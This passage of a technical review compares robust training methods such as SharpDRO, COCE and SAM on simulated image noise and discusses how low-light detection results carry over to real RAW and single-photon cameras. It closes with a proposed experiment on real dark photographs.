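The researchers then changed how common severe noise was in the training set. They made all six levels equally common in one version and reversed the Poisson shares in another, which made severity 5 about 100 times as common as before. Neither change made much difference to balanced accuracy or to the ranking of the methods. SharpDRO's advantage over ERM on this network therefore does not seem to depend on severe images being rare, although it was designed to solve that problem. However, balanced accuracy is not very sensitive to a single level, since a gain of six points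 at severity 5 alone would raise it by only one point.

Changing the network had a far larger effect. The small network had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling (which merges neighbouring values), and two hidden layers. On all three datasets in the 2024 version, both SharpDRO and COCE fell below ERM in balanced accuracy with this network, and SharpDRO fell by far the most.

Holland and Hamada suggest that the small network's losses overlap too much between severity levels. Its losses are also high on many clean images, so the level with the highest loss in a batch, and therefore SharpDRO's weights, may be largely a matter of chance. SharpDRO also had a large gap between training and test loss on this network, which they take as a sign that it emphasised images too corrupted or unusual for the network to learn anything general from.

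These results seem to contradict *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, which describes DRO as effective for small models but prone to overfitting with large ones. They can both be true because the level weights have more influence on a network too small to fit every image, which increases both the benefit of good weights and the harm of bad ones.

In the 2025 revision, which used ten runs per setting and exp(0.1ℓ), SharpDRO again dropped sharply on the small network, but COCE now had the best balanced accuracy. On the Wide ResNet, SharpDRO had higher average accuracy than COCE, but rare severe images barely affect that measure. COCE may have improved on the small network because of the new transformation. CVaR ignores the half of the images with the lowest losses, so a small network may lose accuracy on them, whereas exp(0.1ℓ) gives every image some weight.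 Holland and Hamada did not test this explanation.

The small network is a weak stand-in for the compact classifiers that might run on a phone or a drone. Its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12 to 20%. It also trained with a learning rate and schedule chosen for the Wide ResNet, and these settings may suit some methods better than others. The experiments show that SharpDRO's gains do not carry over to every network, but they do not show at what network size the gains disappear.

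### Training on clean images only

In a further test, Holland and Hamada trained on clean images and added Gaussian noise only to the test images, with the share of images at each severity again following a Poisson distribution. The training data had no severity levels for SharpDRO to weight, so they compared COCE with SAM on the Wide ResNet. COCE's balanced accuracy was never below ERM's, and on CIFAR-10 it matched SAM's with half the gradient computations.

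COCE was also competitive with SAM in average test loss, but this is weaker evidence that it recognizes images better. When a network gives the correct category a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. If COCE makes the network less confident and that probability rises to 5%, the loss falls to 3.0, even though the answer is still wrong.

Matching SAM is also a modest achievement if the noise is easy to simulate. In Rusak and colleagues' experiments, adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy ImageNet pictures far more than either method is likely to. COCE would be more useful for corruption that nobody can simulate, but these tests did not include any.

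None of the experiments used shot noise. In the CIFAR versions of the benchmark, Gaussian noise is about as strong as shot noise at a grey pixel, so the methods might well rank the same under either. But shot noise varies with brightness, and a bright, simple object may remain much easier to recognize than a dark one. The losses at different severity levels would then overlap more, and Holland and Hamada blame such overlap for SharpDRO's failure on the small network.

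## Whether simulated gains hold on real cameras

Tests on real cameras confirm some findings from simulations. Networks recognise more in dim light if they train on several light levels, and retraining a network for dark images works better than adjusting the images for a network left unchanged. The best-performing method is less consistent across tests. Apparently nobody has tested SharpDRO, GroupDRO or COCE on real low-light photographs.

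### What else a dark photograph contains

A dark photograph uses only a small part of the camera's range. *E-VLA* (2026), a paper on robots in dark and blurred scenes, reports that below 75 lux most pixels had values under 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The colours in a RAW image also depend on the light source and the sensor. *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images* (Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting colour casts as strong and presents a dataset covering four cameras and 390 illuminations. Natural light at night is mostly near-infrared, according to *3L-D*, and daytime photographs lack this part of the spectrum. Shortening a daytime exposure therefore doesn't reproduce a night photograph. It also collects less dark current than a night exposure long enough to gather the same number of photons.

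Sensors add their own patterns to images. For *Accurate Simulation Pipeline for Passive Single-Photon Imaging* (2026), Suonsivu, Salmela and colleagues covered a SPAD camera and counted its false detections. The median pixel had 20 per second, but the mean was 265 because a few "hot" pixels fire constantly. Other pixels, which they call "lazy", miss many of the photons their neighbours detect.

When objects move in a dim scene, a shorter exposure reduces blur but makes the image noisier. Sundar and colleagues filmed dim scenes with several conventional cameras. A Canon camera's footage of a city street at 30 frames per second was too dark for a network to detect the cars. A security camera with longer exposures produced brighter but blurred footage. A high-speed camera filmed a moving QR code at 200 frames per second, but its compression rounded the weak signal down to zero.

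Ordinary camera processing can also do damage. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW* that denoising may erase fine structures, particularly in dark areas. Li and Li (2026) add in *FreqAdapt* that filling in missing colours can blur fine patterns and that sharpening can amplify noise. But their measurements suggest that basic processing does little harm. On dark photographs from a Canon camera, a detector scored 24.4% with RAW images and 24.6% with images from a standard converter. A phone's heavier denoising and compression could do more harm.

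The table shows how the main simulation methods treat these effects.

| Effect | ImageNet-C shot noise | Summed binary frames | Unprocessed photograph | Thinned RAW image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pixel values | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Read noise or false detections | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed patterns | no | no | no | too weak |
| Colour of night-time light | no | no | no | no |
| Blur from a longer exposure | no | no | no | no |
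| Camera denoising and compression | light compression only | no | partly, if the program processes the image again | no |

### Person detection in AODRaw

Pais and colleagues studied how well a detector finds people as light decreases. They used the AODRaw test set, which has 2,260 RAW photographs from a Sony camera. Shrinking the photographs would have changed their noise, so the team used versions cut into pieces, which contain 9,650 labelled people. For each person, they calculated the mean number of electrons per pixel inside the bounding box.

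On these real photographs, brightness seemed to make little difference to detection. Pais and colleagues divided the people into ten brightness ranges, each with about 500 correct detections. Mean average precision was 0.32 in the darkest range (3 to 34 electrons) and 0.28 in the brightest (above 5,152). Size mattered far more, with scores of 0.11 for the smallest people and 0.57 for the largest.

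Pais and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of robustness, because fewer than 100 of the people have a mean below 100 electrons per pixel. But their own results contradict that figure, with about 1,500 correct detections in the three of the ten ranges that lie below 96 electrons. If those counts are right, the detector works on real photographs with a few dozen electrons per pixel. The darkest range is too wide to show how well it works below ten electrons.

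The thinned images described earlier isolate the effect of light because the people in them stay the same. With the camera's gain unchanged, the score fell from 0.29 at about 1,000 electrons to 0.10 at 14, and the detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons. Raising the gain prevented most of the loss.

Cameras normally raise their gain in the dark, so the thinned images with raised gain are the fairer comparison with real photographs. At 25 electrons, the score on thinned images was 0.15 with the gain unchanged and 0.27 with it raised. The score on the darkest range of real photographs, which includes that level, was 0.32. The real and thinned results therefore conflict much less than they first appear to, although the two sets of images show different people of different sizes.

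### Comparing thinned images with real ones

Pais and colleagues then checked whether thinned images give the same scores as real dark ones. They paired each of 500 people in dark photographs with a person of similar size in a bright one. They thinned the bright photograph until both people had the same mean electron count, and matched the gain. They did this three times with different people.

The table gives the average scores and their standard deviations. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision averages over ten minimum overlaps, from 50% to 95%.

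| Images | Mean average precision | 50% overlap | 75% overlap | 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, dark | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |
| Thinned | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.01 |
| Darkened without added noise | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.01 |

Scores on thinned and real images agree well overall, but those on thinned images are higher when the boxes have to match closely. The simulation may be missing something that makes real images harder. Alternatively, people may have drawn less accurate boxes on the dark photographs, whereas the thinned images keep boxes drawn in good light.

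The check is more informative about brightness than about noise. Images darkened without added noise scored only 0.03 above the real ones, so noise had little effect at these light levels. Leaving the gain of those images unadjusted had a larger effect, lowering their score from 0.33 to 0.26. A useful test of the simulated noise would need darker photographs. It would also need the same people in both sets, because a difference in scenery could cancel out a difference in noise.

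These findings apply only in part to classifiers. The detector's output counts only if its confidence is at least 0.5, so lower confidence can leave it with no detections. A classifier always gives an answer, so its accuracy falls towards chance instead. Detectors are also penalized for misplaced boxes, which classifiers don't draw. But telling dog breeds apart may take more photons than telling a person from a wall. The sensitivity to gain probably applies to classifiers too, since both kinds of network learn from images with a familiar range of pixel values.

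### Rankings on simulated and real images

A method that works on simulated dark images can fail on real ones. Wang and colleagues compared their detection method, ILLRAW, with RAOD, RAW-Adapter and a detector trained directly on RAW images. ILLRAW replaces the detector's first layer with one that processes green separately from red and blue and accounts for local brightness. RAOD adjusts the range of pixel values, and RAW-Adapter, from Cui and colleagues, learns settings for the camera's processing steps.

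The table gives average precision in per cent. The first column uses simulated darkness, and the others use real low-light photographs. LOD is a collection of 2,230 dark RAW images from a Canon EOS 5D Mark IV. Cascade R-CNN and Deformable DETR are object detectors.

| Method | PASCAL RAW, simulated dark | LOD | AODRaw low light, Cascade R-CNN | AODRaw low light, Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
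| Direct RAW training | 80.3 | 58.5 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| RAOD | 83.9 | 54.2 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| RAW-Adapter | 82.5 | 62.1 | 18.1 | 17.0 |
| ILLRAW | 84.7 | 62.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 |

RAOD beat direct training by 3.6 points on simulated images but was 4.3 points worse on LOD. On AODRaw, both RAOD and RAW-Adapter helped one detector and hurt the other. Only ILLRAW improved on direct training in all four columns, and it beat RAW-Adapter on LOD by just 0.2 points.

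The columns differ in more than simulation. The datasets contain different objects, the PASCAL RAW test used a smaller network than the LOD test, and Wang and colleagues took some of the scores from earlier papers. Still, the reversals show that a lead of a few points on one simulated dataset is weak evidence of a similar lead on a real camera.

Pretraining on simulated images helped slightly. ILLRAW scored 23.3% on all of AODRaw after pretraining on ImageNet images converted to RAW, compared with 23.0% after pretraining on the unconverted images.

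### Recent results on real RAW images

The table lists some of the highest recent scores on real low-light RAW photographs. Li and Li's FreqAdapt method splits an image into waves of different frequencies, then adjusts brightness and structure separately.

| Camera | Light | Objects | Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony A7M3 (AODRaw) | low light | 62 kinds | ILLRAW | 20.9% |
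| Canon EOS 5D Mark IV (LOD) | low light, short exposure | 8 kinds | FreqAdapt | 27.2% |
| Nikon D750 | outdoors, low light | people, bicycles, cars | FreqAdapt | 29.4% |
| Sony RX100 VII | outdoors, low light | people, bicycles, cars | FreqAdapt | 27.3% |

The LOD scores, 27.2% for FreqAdapt and 62.3% for ILLRAW, are on different scales. FreqAdapt's score is an average that includes strict overlap requirements, and FreqAdapt scores 52.6% when the requirement is 50% overlap. Li and Li also trained their detectors from scratch, while Wang and colleagues started from ImageNet weights.

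In tests reported in *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an older method, LIS, did better than either. It scored 67.9% on LOD with the full RAW data, but 60.8% on images reduced to 8 bits. The original files have 14 bits, so a simple conversion to 8 merges every 64 brightness steps into one. In a dark image, that can remove much of the difference between an object and its background.

LOD also includes a longer exposure of each scene. FreqAdapt raised the score from 24.4% to 27.2% on the short exposures and from 31.4% to 35.1% on the long ones, so the gap between them grew from 7.0 to 7.9 points. Similarly, ILLRAW raised the AODRaw score by 4.2 points in low light and by 6.1 in normal light. Both methods thus improved detection in general but didn't narrow the gap between dark and bright images. This could be because information is lost in dark images or because the training doesn't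 suit them.

Li and Li's results also support an earlier finding from simulation that restoring images for a fixed network works less well than retraining it. They trained FreqAdapt with a detector whose weights were fixed after training on ordinary photographs, and the combination scored 18.6% on the Sony night images. The same type of detector scored 25.3% when trained directly on the night images, and 27.6% when trained together with FreqAdapt.

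### Real single-photon cameras

Suonsivu and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, only on simulated data and tested it on images from a real SPAD camera. They trained one version at a single light level, 2.56 lux at the sensor, and another at levels from 0.005 to 2.56 lux. For the test, they printed 256 MNIST test digits on a chart and photographed it in dim light, summing 100 binary frames of 10 microseconds each to make each picture.

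| Light on the chart | Estimated light at the sensor | Trained at one level | Trained at many levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lux | 0.08 lux | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 lux | 0.30 lux | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| 20 lux | 0.50 lux | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| 30 lux | 0.65 lux | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The simulator's formula implies that a fully bright pixel detected about 4 photons in the dimmest test and 33 in the brightest. Training at many light levels helped most in the dimmest test, raising accuracy by 7 points, or about 18 digits. The other differences were two digits or fewer.

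Even at 30 lux, accuracy was 4.8 points below the 96.6% that LeNet achieved on the original digital images. Shot noise is probably not the main reason, because more than doubling the light from 0.30 to 0.65 lux raised accuracy by less than a point. The printing and the lens may have contributed. Hot pixels may have too, because the simulated training images gave every pixel the same rate of false detections and the researchers didn't correct the real pictures for them. The simulator had predicted this camera's average photon counts to within about 4%, so matching the average doesn't guarantee the same accuracy.

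Like the earlier QIS and SPAD photographs of computer screens, these results are better evidence about real noise than about natural scenes. Sundar and colleagues recorded real night scenes with single-photon cameras, but they demonstrated car detection and pose estimation without measuring accuracy on a labelled test set. At 0.02 photons per pixel, their method could not separate motion from shot noise and blurred a picture spinning on a fan. A slower method recovered sharp detail but took about 300 seconds per frame.

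Hardware can fall short of the simulation as well. For *SPICE-HL3* (2025), Rodríguez-Martínez, van der Meer and colleagues mounted a SPAD camera on a small rover in a laboratory that imitates the Moon's surface. The camera took about 100 milliseconds to process each batch of 255 binary frames, which limited it to about ten pictures per second, however short the exposure. For moving sequences, the researchers switched to a mode that outputs 4-bit frames.

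### The missing comparison

None of these real-camera studies includes SharpDRO, GroupDRO or COCE. A brief search for tests of GroupDRO on night or low-light photographs found none, although some may exist. The SharpDRO and COCE experiments described earlier all used simulated corruption.

AODRaw would allow a quick first test, because its labels for normal light, low light, rain and fog could serve as the groups for GroupDRO. But its dark and bright photographs show different scenes, so any gain might come from learning what streets look like at night.

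A cleaner experiment would photograph the same objects at several measured light levels, the design suggested earlier for separating the effects of scarce training data from those of lost information. The equipment behind *3L-D* can already do much of this. Its night levels range from about 1,000 down to 0.1 millilux, and it keeps successive pictures aligned to less than a pixel. Experimenters would have to replace its current scenes, which are scale models of landscapes and cities, with objects from labelled categories.

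They would also have to choose light levels bright enough for objects to be recognisable. In *3L-D*, the correlation between a dark image and its bright counterpart was 0.99 at the brightest night level, 0.88 at the third and 0.23 at the fifth. Levels between the extremes would probably distinguish the methods best. A grey card in each picture would give the number of electrons per pixel, so that results from different cameras could be compared.

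Every method would train on the same photographs, with dark ones as rare as in the Poisson severity model. Each training object should appear at only one light level, or the network could learn to recognize a dark object from a bright photograph of it. The comparison should include ordinary training, equal sampling from all light levels, SAM, COCE, and SharpDRO both as described in its paper and as implemented in its code. One version of GroupDRO should use a strong weight penalty or early stopping, since it worked best that way in other tests. All methods need the same network, similar computation and equal tuning effort.

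The test would have to be large, because SharpDRO led its best rivals on simulated shot noise by only about 2.5 points. If two methods have accuracy near 80%, an experimenter would need about 4,000 independent test pictures at each light level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Testing both methods on the same pictures would reduce that number, but photographing the same object from several angles would increase it. Each method would also need perhaps ten training runs to show how much its accuracy varies by chance.

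A second round would add thinned copies of the bright training photographs to every method's training data, and could also test student-teacher training and Photon Net. If ordinary training with these copies matched SharpDRO on the real dark photographs, reweighting would be unnecessary wherever the noise can be simulated.

To test the simulation directly, the experimenters could use the same photographs, thinning each bright test picture to the light level of its real dark counterpart and comparing a network's predictions on the two. Both show the same object from the same position, so a consistent difference in predictions must come from the light, the sensor or the simulation. Repeating the test with moving objects and a second camera would show whether the ranking of methods depends on blur or on one sensor's noise.
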